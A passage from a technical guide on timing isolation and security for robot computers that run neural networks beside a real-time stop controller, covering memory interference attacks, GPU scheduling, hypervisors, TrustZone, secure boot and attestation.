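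They then used three cores to direct writes at a single bank. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a program reading a large array on the fourth core took 88 times as long, although the attacking programs wrote less than 440 MB/s. Programs that read from all the banks moved the most data and did the least harm, so a monitor that checks only for heavy memory traffic could miss the attack. The attacker needs to know which addresses belong to which bank, but the researchers worked that out from access times.

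*Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes an earlier attack that fills the shared cache's slots for unfinished fetches. The attack increased execution times by a factor of up to 111.

| Platform | Slowed program | Interference | Execution time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockchip RK3588 | object tracker | one other core | up to 1.10× | Pradhan and colleagues |
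| Rockchip RK3568 | object tracker | writes from one other core | up to 1.59× | Pradhan and colleagues |
| DGX Spark | robot perception and data retrieval | language model on the GPU | 1.7 to 2.5× | Zhang and Ma |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | sequential memory reads | attack on one DRAM bank | 88× | Sullivan and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 4 and Odroid XU4 | synthetic and real programs | attack on the shared cache | up to 111× | *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* |

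An ordinary neural network is unlikely to send all its traffic to one bank by chance, so the two largest figures indicate what an attacker could do after taking over one of the detector's libraries. For normal operation on a chip with a busy GPU, a factor of about two is more realistic.

### The effect of doubled execution times

Doubling every execution time in the earlier three-task example gives these response times:

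| Task | C (ms) | T and deadline (ms) | Longest response (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 40 |

For task 3, the calculation now starts at 8 ms:

- 8 + ⌈8/5⌉ × 2 + ⌈8/10⌉ × 4 = 8 + 4 + 4 = 16
- 8 + ⌈16/5⌉ × 2 + ⌈16/10⌉ × 4 = 8 + 8 + 8 = 24
- The next four steps give 30, 32, 38 and 40.
- 8 + ⌈40/5⌉ × 2 + ⌈40/10⌉ × 4 = 8 + 16 + 16 = 40

The response time of task 3 has risen from 8 to 40 ms, twice its deadline. In every 10 ms, task 1 runs twice and task 2 once, which takes 8 ms and leaves 2 ms for task 3. Task 3 needs 8 ms of processor time, so it finishes after 40 ms. By then two more of its runs are due, and it falls further behind with each period. Tasks 1 and 2 still meet their deadlines, so testing only those two would not reveal the problem.

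### Dividing the shared cache

One remedy is to reserve part of the shared cache for the safety task. On many recent Arm chips, the DynamIQ Shared Unit can divide the cache into up to four parts. On the RK3568, Pradhan and colleagues gave the object tracker half of the cache, which reduced its slowdown from 1.28 to 1.08 times when the other core was reading memory.

When the other core was writing, the same division did not help. The tracker took 1.63 times as long, compared with 1.59 times without any division. With only a quarter of the cache, it took 2.8 times as long, probably because its data no longer fitted. Confining the interfering program to a smaller part of the cache also causes more of its requests to miss the cache and go to DRAM, where they compete with the tracker's requests at the memory controller.

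The researchers had to change the boards' firmware before Linux could use the feature. Cache colouring, in which an operating system or hypervisor chooses which physical memory pages each program receives, can get a similar result without the feature. Neither method was consistently better in the researchers' tests with realistic programs.

### Limiting memory traffic

A memory-bandwidth budget limits how much data a core may fetch in each short period. MemGuard, the best-known software version, tracks memory accesses with the processor's built-in counters. When a core uses up its budget, MemGuard stops it until the next period begins.

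A budget that protects against the worst case must be very small, because it has to hold even if all the traffic goes to one bank. In a simulated four-core chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit the three less critical cores to 53 MB/s to keep the protected program's slowdown to about 10%. At that rate, reading one uncompressed full-HD colour image of about 6 MB would take more than 100 ms, so the warehouse vehicle's detector, which processes an image every 50 ms, could not run on those cores.

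A proposed design gives each bank its own budget. Traffic spread across eight banks can then use up to eight times as much total bandwidth, while an attack on one bank meets the same limit as before. In simulation, ordinary programs on the restricted cores ran 5.74 times as fast on average as under a single budget, and the protected program took at most 13% longer than when it ran alone. The extra circuits would enlarge the chip by less than half a percent and lower its maximum clock speed by 3%, but no one has yet measured the design on a manufactured chip.

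Arm addresses both problems with MPAM (Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring), which attaches a partition number to each memory request. Caches and memory controllers can use that number to apply a limit. *Security and Safety by Isolation*, a guide on a personal website, argues that a safety case is incomplete without such limits, because an SMMU blocks forbidden accesses but does not prevent excessive permitted ones. The guide also describes the resulting cache behaviour as deterministic, which is optimistic. Pradhan and colleagues warn that such features target average performance and can fail in unusual cases.

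Evidence about MPAM is scarce. In 2025, Pradhan and colleagues could find no processor that implemented it, and Zhang and Ma report that the DGX Spark's firmware does not enable it. Even where MPAM works, a limit on total bandwidth would still allow the single-bank attack unless the limit were very low.

### Dedicated cores

Reserving a core for the safety task keeps other programs from taking its processor time, but the core sits idle whenever the task has no work. The core also still shares the path to memory with other cores. On the Jetson AGX Orin, Pradhan and colleagues observed interference even between cores in separate clusters. Each cluster has a cache shared by its own cores, but the interference occurs because all the clusters also share another cache.

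*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that reserving a core for the program that sends work to a GPU did not prevent long delays when the other cores were loaded with file and memory operations. One image classifier had a median time of 0.83 ms, but its slowest run took 98 ms longer than its fastest. The program still had to call NVIDIA's driver for every image, and those calls share parts of the operating system with everything else on the machine.

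### How a GPU queues and interrupts work

A program uses a GPU by submitting kernels, which are functions that run on many of the GPU's cores at once and are unrelated to the operating-system kernel. *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA's Jetson boards share the GPU among processes. The driver keeps a list of the processes that have submitted work, and the GPU gives each one a time slice of about 1 ms in turn. The driver ignores the priorities the operating system assigns, so a safety-related detector waits its turn behind a program that draws a display.

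Switching a GPU between processes takes time because the GPU has to save a large amount of register data. Wang and colleagues measured an average of more than 0.2 ms per switch on two Jetson boards. If a detector needs 10 ms of GPU time and alternates 1 ms slices with one other process that keeps the GPU busy, each 1 ms of its progress can take 2.4 ms (two slices and two switches), so it finishes after about 24 ms.

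The GPU has to finish the current thread block, a group of threads that it runs as a unit, before it can interrupt a computation. That wait is usually short, but software often has no way to request the interruption. Once a program has submitted a long series of kernels, it can't withdraw them. Some robot models run for a long time. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), a model that generates a robot's next movements took about 144 ms on a Jetson Thor and 440 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin.

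Wang and colleagues modified the GPU driver to take priorities into account. Programs mark where their GPU work begins and ends, and the driver removes less urgent processes from the list while that work runs. On a Jetson Xavier NX, the most urgent task needed about 11 ms in total. Its slowest response in a 30-second test was 45.3 ms with the standard driver and 10.2 ms with the modified one. Each change to the list can take about 1 ms, which makes the method less suitable for very short GPU jobs.

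### Splitting a GPU between programs

Programs can also run side by side on different parts of a GPU. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compared two of NVIDIA's methods. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the compute units and the memory system in hardware. Green contexts divide only the compute units, so the programs still compete for memory.

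On the A100, a data-centre GPU, MIG kept late results close to zero for a medium-sized network, but a few appeared with larger networks. The Jetson Orin boards in the study don't support MIG, so the researchers used green contexts instead. On the small Orin Nano, two networks running in separate halves of the GPU still delayed each other. Their combined power draw came close to the board's 20 W limit, so the board cut the GPU's clock speed to about half. Most of the late results disappeared on the larger AGX Orin, where each program had the same number of compute units but more power was available.

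A shared power limit can therefore also let one program slow another, even when caches or compute units are divided between them. Splitting the GPU also slows a program when the other half is idle. On the Orin Nano, the highest reliable rate for the small network MobileNetV2 fell from 134 to 79 images per second.

Neural processing units (NPUs) are accelerators built only for neural networks, and some have a more predictable internal design. *eIQ Neutron* (2025) describes NXP's Neutron NPU, which uses software-managed on-chip memory instead of a cache. The compiler schedules the use of each part of that memory in advance and must avoid conflicts, because the hardware does not resolve them. This should make the computation time easier to predict. But the NPU fetches data from main memory through a single channel, and traffic from the rest of the chip can delay those transfers.

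### Holding back inference to protect the processor

If software can't recall GPU work, it can submit less of it at a time. Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, uses the fact that a neural network runs layer by layer and that each layer reads a known amount of data. Ripple learns how long each processor task takes without interference and how much each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays it. It then calculates an allowance:

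allowed GPU traffic = (deadline − time without interference) / delay per gigabyte

For example, a task that takes 50 ms alone and slows by 10 ms for each gigabyte of GPU traffic can tolerate 2 GB of that traffic and still meet a 70 ms deadline. One of the language models in the study reads 15.2 GB to produce a single token, a piece of a word. Ripple therefore has to release the model's layers in small groups and wait between groups if the allowance runs out.

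In tests with four combinations of robot tasks and AI models, Ripple kept every processor task's missed deadlines below 2%. Simply pausing the AI models whenever a processor task was active did not work, because each pause took effect only after the model had finished its current pass. A pass took about 70 ms for a token and 285 ms for an image, longer than many of the tasks' deadlines. In one test, the worst-affected task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines.

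A 2% limit may be acceptable for updating an obstacle map, but it would allow two missed deadlines every second in a stop controller that runs 100 times a second. Ripple also depends on models that can pause between layers. It detects delays only after they happen, so it can't guarantee that the next delay will be within the limit.

### Taking the processor out of the loop

Sinha and colleagues at NVIDIA tried the opposite approach and let the GPU run the whole loop. The processor sets up the work once, and then the GPU checks for new camera data, runs the network and sends out the result. Under the load that had caused the 98 ms gap, the fastest and slowest runs differed by at most 0.086 ms for each of the five networks they tested.

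In a camera-to-display test on an NVIDIA IGX Orin computer with a separate GPU, the method reduced the slowest response from 18.8 to 13.4 ms. It needs cameras and output devices that the GPU can access directly, and it does not control competition for the GPU's cache or memory. It has not yet been connected to motor controllers.

Launching GPU work from an RTOS might avoid some of Linux's delays, but few RTOSes support it. According to Sinha and colleagues, QNX is the only commercial RTOS that supports CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU computing, and it supports only a safety-certified subset.

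### Context switching and watchdogs in hardware

*Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* lists hardware context switching and an execution watchdog among the features that support freedom from interference on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer. Context switching lets the GPU pause one program's work and run another's. A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm when work runs too long. NVIDIA gives no timing figures for either feature and provides its detailed safety guidance only under a confidentiality agreement.

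A watchdog can only detect a late result, not prevent the delay. The warehouse vehicle's safety distance therefore has to include how far the vehicle travels during the watchdog's time limit and while the stop controller reacts. A shorter limit reduces this distance but causes more unnecessary stops, because ordinary inference times vary.

### Which delays have a calculated limit

The memory chip's data sheet gives a firm lower limit on how fast one bank can serve requests. Sullivan and colleagues' measurements on four platforms came within about 12% of the calculated values. A particular program's wait is harder to bound because it also depends on how many requests are ahead and how the controller reorders them. The researchers found their 53 MB/s budget by trying different values.

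Developers can also calculate a limit on how long a task waits in a GPU's queue. For the most urgent task in their test, Wang and colleagues calculated a maximum response time of 60 ms with the standard driver and 16 ms with their own, and the observed times stayed below both limits. But the calculation used execution times that they had measured by running the programs and then rounded up. If memory traffic made the GPU work take longer than in those runs, the limits would no longer hold.

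Engineers mostly rely on measurements to estimate how long GPU work and driver calls take. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), which models a Jetson AGX Xavier for safety analysis, notes that GPUs schedule work for high throughput and that their many parallel threads make worst-case times harder to calculate. The driver calls that delayed Sinha and colleagues' classifier have no guaranteed maximum duration.

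A measured time also applies only to the load used in the test. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, the network took 73.7 ms on a busy main processor, but averaged 104 ms when memory, disk and wireless load were added. The slowest 1% of results took at least 165 ms, against a limit of 100 ms.

The measuring equipment can also fail. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* compared a Jetson board's own timing records with electrical signals that the board sent to an external recorder. In each of three runs with heavy disk writing, the board recorded all 100 inferences, but the recorder missed some or all of the signals. The board or the recording computer may have caused the loss, which could not be detected from the board's records alone.

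## Running Linux and a real-time system side by side under a hypervisor

The detector in the warehouse vehicle depends on a neural-network framework and GPU software whose developers mainly target Linux, while the stop controller needs a real-time kernel. A hypervisor divides the chip into virtual machines so that both operating systems, called guests, can run at once. It must prevent Linux from accessing the stop controller's memory and devices, even if the Linux kernel fails or an attacker takes it over.

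### Assigning cores and memory

A guest's instructions run directly on the processor, and the hypervisor intervenes only when the guest attempts an operation it is not allowed to perform. According to QNX, the hardware then stops the guest and notifies the hypervisor, which saves the guest's state, completes the operation and lets the guest resume. Each of these interruptions, called a guest exit, takes time. The hypervisor can intervene because it runs at a higher privilege level than the Linux kernel.

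In QNX's hypervisor, each virtual machine is a process called qvm, and each of its virtual processors is a thread. According to QNX's *Hypervisor security*, the designer can tie a virtual processor to one physical core, and the guest cannot move it. On a four-core chip, Linux might get three cores and the stop controller the fourth. If Linux and the stop controller share a core, the designer can give the stop controller a higher priority than all of Linux. In either arrangement, the two still compete for caches and memory, which all the cores share.

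Memory protection relies on a second translation of every address. Linux's page tables still translate a program's virtual addresses, but only into intermediate addresses, which Linux treats as physical. The processor then translates these again using tables that Linux cannot change, which Arm calls Stage 2 page tables.

For example, the detector might write to virtual address 0x5000. Linux's tables translate this to 0x81005000, and the hypervisor's tables translate that to 0xC1005000, where the data is stored. Suppose a faulty driver changes Linux's tables so that they point to 0x90000000, the physical address of the stop controller's speed value. The processor still applies the second translation, so the write can't reach the speed value. If the hypervisor's tables have an entry for 0x90000000, it leads to memory that belongs to Linux. If they have none, the hardware blocks the write.

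A GPU under Linux's control bypasses these tables, so the SMMU must translate its addresses in two stages as well. According to QNX, the host first limits the device to the memory of the guest that uses it. The guest can then request a narrower limit for each device, to protect itself from its own hardware. In 2022, QNX noted that Linux guests did not support the service that makes this request. A misprogrammed GPU in the warehouse vehicle could therefore overwrite any part of Linux, but not the stop controller.

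### Interrupts and devices

Every hardware interrupt goes to the hypervisor first. QNX's *Interrupts* gives the sequence for one that belongs to a guest:

1. The microkernel saves the state of the interrupted guest, identifies the interrupt and masks it.
2. The qvm process delivers a virtual interrupt to the guest.
3. When the guest has handled it, the qvm process unmasks the real one.

If a faulty camera raises interrupts continuously, Linux may spend all its time handling them, but masking keeps the interrupts from overwhelming the hypervisor or the other guests. A configuration option can unmask a device's interrupts earlier, which removes that protection.

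A guest can use a device through emulation, para-virtualization or pass-through. QNX's *Virtual devices* compares the first two, and QNX documents pass-through separately.

| Method | How it works | Driver in the guest | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated | Software imitates a real device | The usual driver for that device | Can cause many guest exits |
| Para-virtualized | The guest's driver sends requests to a program outside the guest | A special driver, often for the VIRTIO standard | Someone may have to write the driver, and the guest depends on the outside program |
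| Pass-through | The guest controls the physical device | The usual driver for that device | Normally only one guest can use the device |

In the warehouse vehicle, pass-through would suit the GPU and the camera, because they move large amounts of data and only Linux needs them. A para-virtualized disk would let Linux store files without controlling the drive. Pass-through is harder for some devices because the guest has no access to the clocks that drive them. The designer then has to modify the guest's driver or add a virtual device that intercepts the driver's attempts to change the clock.

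### Safety programs on the host or in their own machine

"We need to protect the system from Linux", as conference slides from NVIDIA (2025) put it. QNX and NVIDIA do this with different arrangements.

QNX Hypervisor for Safety 8.0 extends the QNX microkernel. QNX explains in a March 2026 brief that programs can run directly on this host system, next to the virtual machines. The stop controller and the motor driver would then be ordinary QNX processes, with Linux as a guest. QNX also sells a hypervisor without safety certification, but rules out its use in safety-related production systems in *About This Guide*.

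NVIDIA's Halos Core, the base software for its IGX Thor robot computer, comes in two configurations. One runs Linux on the main processor and a small real-time system on each of two other components, a safety island and a separate safety microcontroller. The other adds NVIDIA's hypervisor, which runs a Linux virtual machine for AI and a QNX virtual machine for safety functions. NVIDIA launched both as early-access products.

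With QNX's hypervisor, the stop controller relies on the microkernel and its process manager, the virtualization extension, the SMMU service and the drivers it uses. It would need most of these even without Linux on the chip. The qvm process that manages Linux runs outside the microkernel, so a bug in qvm should not disable the microkernel. According to QNX's security guide, qvm also runs as little code as possible at the highest privilege level. But the release notes for version 8.0.4 describe a faster mode in which host processes and the microkernel run at the same privilege level. A designer who wants that mode should ask QNX what still separates the host processes from the microkernel.

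In NVIDIA's arrangement, the stop controller relies on both the QNX kernel in its own virtual machine and NVIDIA's hypervisor underneath. According to QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics*, NVIDIA's hypervisor separates the QNX and AI parts, so QNX's certificates alone cannot establish that separation.

The hypervisor may also depend on helper programs. NVIDIA's *Foundation Virtualization Stack*, which covers an older automotive release, lists one partition that manages servers for shared hardware and another that monitors each guest with a watchdog. If Halos Core keeps this structure, a fault in one of these servers could affect both virtual machines.

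NVIDIA presents Halos Core as the successor to DriveOS, its software for cars. However, NVIDIA's *Virtualization Concepts*, from the DriveOS documentation for the Orin chip, says that developers can run "QNX or Linux, but not both". Experience with DriveOS on Orin is therefore only indirect evidence about running QNX and Linux together.

An advantage of NVIDIA's arrangement is that Linux and the hypervisor can keep running if the QNX kernel crashes, and could still report the failure. On QNX's hypervisor, a microkernel crash stops everything on the main processor. The stop controller fails in both cases, so another device has to stop the vehicle.

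### When Linux crashes

Suppose Linux is running under QNX's hypervisor and a GPU driver bug freezes its kernel while the warehouse vehicle is moving at 2 m/s. The last detection, "no person ahead", is still in shared memory with a valid checksum, but the stop controller can detect that it is old because the sequence number has stopped changing. If the controller allows 100 ms without a new number and checks every 10 ms, it starts braking within 110 ms of the last update. The vehicle travels up to 0.22 m in that time and another 1 m while braking.

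The hypervisor may take much longer to detect that Linux has frozen, because it cannot monitor what happens inside a guest and a frozen Linux can look like a busy one. QNX provides a virtual watchdog, a timer that a program in the guest has to reset regularly. QNX's *Watchdogs* gives an example with a 3-second timeout, which becomes 6 seconds on Arm because the timer counts down twice. At 2 m/s, the vehicle would travel 12 m in that time. The watchdog is therefore useful for restarting Linux, but the stop controller has to trigger braking. The watchdog also needs a Linux module that most distributions disable by default.

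When the watchdog expires, it can terminate the qvm process, and Linux with it. The hypervisor can also terminate a virtual machine if it detects a condition it was not designed to handle. According to QNX's *Design safe states*, it does so when the problem is confined to that machine, and the host keeps running. Otherwise the whole hypervisor shuts down, which usually means a reboot. QNX guarantees these outcomes only if the developer follows the safety manual.

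After Linux stops, its GPU may still be writing results to memory. QNX's *Quiescing devices during guest shutdown* calls such writes "very dangerous". The SMMU confines them to Linux's memory, but the host reclaims that memory when the virtual machine ends and could give it to another program. The device therefore has to stop before the host reclaims the memory. For the safety version of its hypervisor, QNX requires developers to supply a virtual device that switches off the guest's hardware during shutdown.

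The host can then start a new copy of the virtual machine. The termination was like a power cut for Linux, and QNX's *Shutting down guests* warns that the guest's file system may be corrupt. The stop controller should keep the vehicle stationary until fresh detections arrive, and the designer has to decide whether a person must also approve the restart.

If the whole hypervisor shuts down instead, so does the stop controller. QNX makes the board's reboot code responsible for putting the entire system in a safe state. In the warehouse vehicle, the motor electronics could help by braking whenever commands stop arriving.

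In NVIDIA's arrangement, the stop controller would run in the QNX virtual machine, where it would also read a sequence number that no longer changes. It could brake without waiting for NVIDIA's hypervisor to detect the crash.

### A pendulum and a rover with two domains

Nesti and colleagues tested this kind of separation on a pendulum and a rover they built. Both used an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip and CLARE, a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware. A "rich" domain ran the neural network under Linux, and a "safe" domain read the safety sensors and controlled the motors. Software in the safe domain selected either the network's output or that of a simpler controller.

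A motor kept the pendulum upright by turning the arm that held it. Linux had three cores and 2 GB of memory, and the safe domain ran the Erika3 RTOS on one core with 256 MB. Every 4 ms, the safe domain measured the angles of the arm and pendulum, sent the angles and their speeds to Linux, and read the network's command from a port that held only the latest message. Linux could not access the motor or the sensors directly.

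A safety monitor ran every 2 ms at the highest priority. It checked whether Linux had sent a fresh command, and it calculated an instability index from the state of the pendulum:

V = xᵀPx

Here x contains the two angles and two speeds, measured from the balanced position, and P is a fixed matrix. The researchers chose P so that the simple controller should recover from every state with V below 1. The monitor took control away from the network when V reached 1 and returned it only when V fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back.

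The slowest times over 10,000 samples for the safe domain's work, which was reading the sensors, exchanging data with Linux, calculating V and choosing a controller, add up to less than 13 microseconds. The full exchange with the network could take almost the whole 4 ms period, so nearly all of the delay and its variation came from outside the safe domain.

The researchers acknowledge that the monitor checks only the current state, not the state that the next command will produce, so one very bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. They never saw this happen. They also tested states on the boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the simple controller recovered from every state they tested. Such a test cannot cover every state or every difference between the model and the real pendulum.

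The rover drove along a corridor about 20 m long. Each domain had two cores, its own Ethernet port and its own USB port. The domains communicated through two shared-memory buffers, one for each direction. The safe domain limited the speed to 1.5 m/s when the laser scanner found an obstacle nearby and to 1 m/s when the obstacle was closer. If it was closer still, the rover stopped until a person approved a restart. When the researchers commanded the rover to drive towards a wall at close to its top speed, it stopped in time.

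To simulate an attack, the researchers used the rich domain's internet connection to double the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, but the safe domain limited its speed near the walls, and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision. The experiment tested the speed limits, but the researchers did not break into Linux or attack the hypervisor, so it is not evidence that CLARE would resist an attacker.

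A 64-byte message went from the safe domain to the rich domain and back within 10 microseconds in more than 99% of 10,000 attempts. Dozens of exchanges could still have been slower, so 10 microseconds is a typical time rather than an upper limit. In all 3,000 measured cycles, the rover's safety program finished within its 100 ms deadline, including the wait for the network.

The rover's safe domain ran Ubuntu Linux because the researchers needed its drivers and robot software. They removed unnecessary services and internet access, but a fault in the Linux kernel could still have disabled the safety functions. Only the pendulum experiment combined Linux with an RTOS. Both networks were small enough to run on the main processor, so the experiments did not test whether the hypervisor could contain a GPU or the memory traffic of a large model. Three of the researchers hold equity in Accelerat,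 the company that makes CLARE; two of them sit on its board and the third is an employee.

### Where the separation can fail

A shared device creates a dependency between virtual machines. QNX gives the example of a loudspeaker that a safety guest uses for warnings and Linux uses for music. If Linux controlled the loudspeaker, a Linux crash would silence the warnings. QNX therefore assigns it to the safety guest, which can prioritize its own sounds and refuse requests from Linux. But the safety guest then has to process requests from untrusted software, and a bug in the code that handles them could let an attacker in. Putting the shared driver on the host protects it from guest crashes, but the host then has to process those untrusted requests.

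Nesti and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving the laser scanner to the safe domain, which sent distance measurements to Linux. This required separate ports for the safe and rich domains, and the researchers had to revise the communication software several times before it was fast and reliable.

Memory protection cannot reject a harmful message, because messages are meant to cross the boundary. With shared memory, Linux can also change a value after the stop controller checks it but before the controller uses it. The controller should therefore copy the whole message into its own memory and check the copy. It also needs a limit on how long it waits for a reply, and Nesti and colleagues included one in the rover.

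A hypervisor enforces its configuration even when it is wrong. According to QNX's *Protection strategies*, a virtual machine does not start if the designer has assigned one of its devices twice. Elsewhere, QNX tells designers never to pass a DMA device to more than one guest and to ask for advice before sharing other pass-through devices, so relying on the startup check alone would be unwise. Such a check also cannot detect a valid setting that the designer did not intend. If a designer accidentally assigns the motor electronics to Linux instead of the stop controller, each device still has only one owner, so the check passes.

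Fixing the configuration at startup prevents a compromised guest from giving itself more memory or devices later. QNX still allows a few changes while a virtual machine is running, such as moving its virtual processors to other cores or changing their priorities. A mistake in these changes could put Linux on the stop controller's core at a higher priority than the controller, which could then miss its deadlines even though its memory remained protected.

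The hypervisor is a common point of failure. An error in its second-stage page tables could expose the stop controller's memory to Linux, and a crash could stop both systems at once. An attacker who controls the Linux kernel can repeatedly trigger guest exits and send malformed requests to virtual devices to look for such an error. Removing unneeded virtual devices reduces the code the attacker can reach, but every guest exit still runs hypervisor code.

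## What a trusted execution environment protects

A hypervisor keeps Linux out of the stop controller's memory while the warehouse vehicle is running. It can't protect against an attacker who replaced the hypervisor or the neural network in the vehicle's flash memory before the vehicle started. The vehicle needs checking code that the attacker cannot alter to detect such a replacement. It also needs a secret key that Linux cannot read, so that it can prove to a server which software it runs. A TEE and the startup code beneath it provide both.

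### Two worlds on one processor

TrustZone, Arm's hardware for TEEs, splits a processor into a normal world and a secure world. Linux and any hypervisor run in the normal world, and a small trusted operating system with a few services runs in the secure world. The worlds take turns on the same cores. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), a guide to TrustZone on large processors, describes how a core moves between them. Suppose a program under Linux wants to sign a message with a key that only the secure world can read:

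1. The program calls a library, which writes the request into memory that both worlds can access and alerts a driver in the Linux kernel.
2. The driver executes a secure monitor call, an instruction that ordinary programs cannot use.
3. The core enters the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the processor. The monitor saves Linux's registers, loads those of the trusted operating system and changes the bit that determines the core's world.
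4. The trusted operating system passes the request to its signing service, which signs the message and writes the result into the shared memory.
5. The monitor switches back, and Linux continues.

The key never leaves the secure world, but Linux can change the request while it waits in shared memory. Arm therefore tells developers to treat everything from the normal world as possibly malicious. If the signing service accepts any well-formed request, an attacker who controls Linux can get their own messages signed without stealing the key.

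The hardware also gives each world its own physical addresses, as if every address had one extra bit. Whatever Linux writes in its page tables, its addresses lead to normal-world memory, while secure software can access memory in both worlds. A controller divides main memory into regions for the two worlds, and only secure software can change the division. *MATEE* (2026), a paper on TrustZone security, describes a second controller that protects devices in the same way. If the maker reserves the motor electronics for the secure world, Linux cannot command the motor even after an attacker has taken over its kernel. Otherwise, the attacker can drive the motor directly without attacking the TEE.

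Neural networks are harder to protect this way. Many GPUs and other devices that access memory directly cannot distinguish between the two worlds, so the chip designer either fixes such a device to one world or puts an SMMU in front of it. If a GPU can access only normal-world memory, the detector's weights and images must be there, where Linux can read and change them. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) proposes running encrypted AI programs inside TrustZone on the main processor instead. Secure on-chip memory is typically only a few hundred kilobytes, so most networks would need a reserved part of main memory, which an attacker with physical access can read or modify more easily.

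### From the boot ROM to a signed neural network

Secure boot is a chain in which each program checks the next before starting it. According to *CyFence* (2025), a research design that uses TrustZone to protect the controllers of physical machines, the first code always runs in the secure state. In the warehouse vehicle, the chain could look like this:

1. The boot ROM, whose code nobody can change after manufacture, loads a second program from flash memory and checks its signature.
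2. The second program sets up main memory, then loads and checks the trusted operating system and the normal world's firmware.
3. The firmware checks the hypervisor, which checks the stop controller and Linux.
4. Before the detector starts, a program checks the file that contains the neural network.

To sign a file, the maker computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The vehicle checks the signature with the matching public key. That key can be stored in ordinary flash memory because permanent fuses on the chip hold the key's hash, so the vehicle can detect a substituted key.

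An old version of a program still has a valid signature. In Arm's example, version 4 of the firmware fixes a flaw in version 3, and an attacker tries to reinstall version 3. The chip has a counter that can only increase, and each update raises it, so the startup code can detect the older version. The neural network needs similar protection, because otherwise an attacker could reinstall an early, correctly signed detector that often missed people in dark coats.

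Step 4 is the weakest step because Linux loads the network. If a Linux program does the check, an attacker who controls Linux can skip it. If the secure world does the check, the attacker can submit the genuine file and then run a different one. The check can prevent this substitution only if the environment that checks the network also runs it. Even then, a valid signature shows only that the maker released the file and nobody has changed it since.

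The maker also has to decide what happens when a check fails. Arm notes that a failure in the second program usually prevents the device from starting, but the device may still run with reduced functions if only the trusted operating system fails. If the warehouse vehicle's neural network failed its check, the vehicle could still start the stop controller and use it to stay stationary.

### Proving to a server what the vehicle runs

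With remote attestation, another computer can check the vehicle's software. The warehouse's server sends the vehicle a fresh random number. Protected code in the vehicle computes hashes of the installed software, signs them together with the random number, and returns the result. The server verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions. The random number lets the server detect an old report resent by an attacker.

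Hayton suggests that such a report could help decide whether to enable a vehicle's autonomous functions (*Trusted Execution Environments*, slides from GlobalPlatform, the body that standardises TEEs). In the warehouse, the server could refuse to give jobs to a vehicle with an unapproved detector.

A report covers only the moment of measurement. If the protected code measured the detector at startup, a later attack on the running program would not change the hashes. Repeated measurement catches more, but *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026) explains that malware can evade it by interrupting a measurement and moving itself into memory that the protected code has already checked. Designers therefore often block interrupts until the measurement is complete, which can stop the control software on a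 small processor.

### TrustZone on microcontrollers

Motor control often runs on a microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory and devices. Arm's TrustZone for microcontrollers also has two worlds but no central monitor. According to *LPC5500 TrustZone*, a training presentation from the chipmaker NXP, each secure function can have its own entry point. Non-secure code can enter the secure world only at these points, where a special instruction switches the processor to the secure state.

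The RTOS and its control tasks usually run in the non-secure world, while the secure world contains a few small security services. *SMARM+* (2026), a paper on attestation for real-time devices, explains that an attacker who controls all the non-secure software still cannot read or change secure code and data. But a stop controller in this arrangement is part of the non-secure software, so the TEE protects the device's keys and not its braking code.

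Both worlds share one core and one interrupt controller. Secure code can switch off the non-secure world's interrupts, including the regular timer signal, or tick, that many RTOSes use to count time. The hardware remembers only one missed tick. If a secure service blocks interrupts for a time A and ticks are T apart, with A longer than T, the RTOS loses on average

A/T − 1 ticks.

Joia Neto and colleagues measured how far the clock falls behind on an Arm Cortex-M33 with a tick every 0.1 ms. Attesting 256 KB of flash memory put the clock 238 ms behind, or about 2,380 ticks, in the RTOS FreeRTOS and 202 ms behind in Zephyr, another RTOS. Installing a 128 KB update put both about 2.9 seconds behind. A stop controller that runs every 10 ms would miss at least 20 runs during one attestation, and a vehicle moving at 2 m/s would travel 40 to 48 cm in that time. The researchers' remedy corrects the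 clock afterwards, but the controller still cannot act while the service is running. The maker should therefore schedule such services for when the vehicle is stationary.

### Security modules, SGX and Realms

A hardware security module (HSM) stores keys and performs cryptography in separate hardware. Manthe's *Trusted Execution Environments in Automotive Real-Time Systems*, a conference paper that also promotes a software alternative, describes the typical HSM as a coprocessor inside a vehicle's microcontroller. It has its own firmware and a random number generator, and it supports secure boot and the immobiliser. The simplest of the three common HSM classes has no processor of its own, and only the most capable has hardware for public-key signatures.

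Manthe writes that strict separation prevents attacks on the host system from affecting a TEE. That is true of an HSM's stored keys, but the host can still send the HSM requests, so an attacker who controls the host may be able to use a key without seeing it. An HSM with its own processor does not depend on Linux's scheduler, which makes it hard to starve of processor time, but it normally runs security functions rather than the vehicle's control loop.

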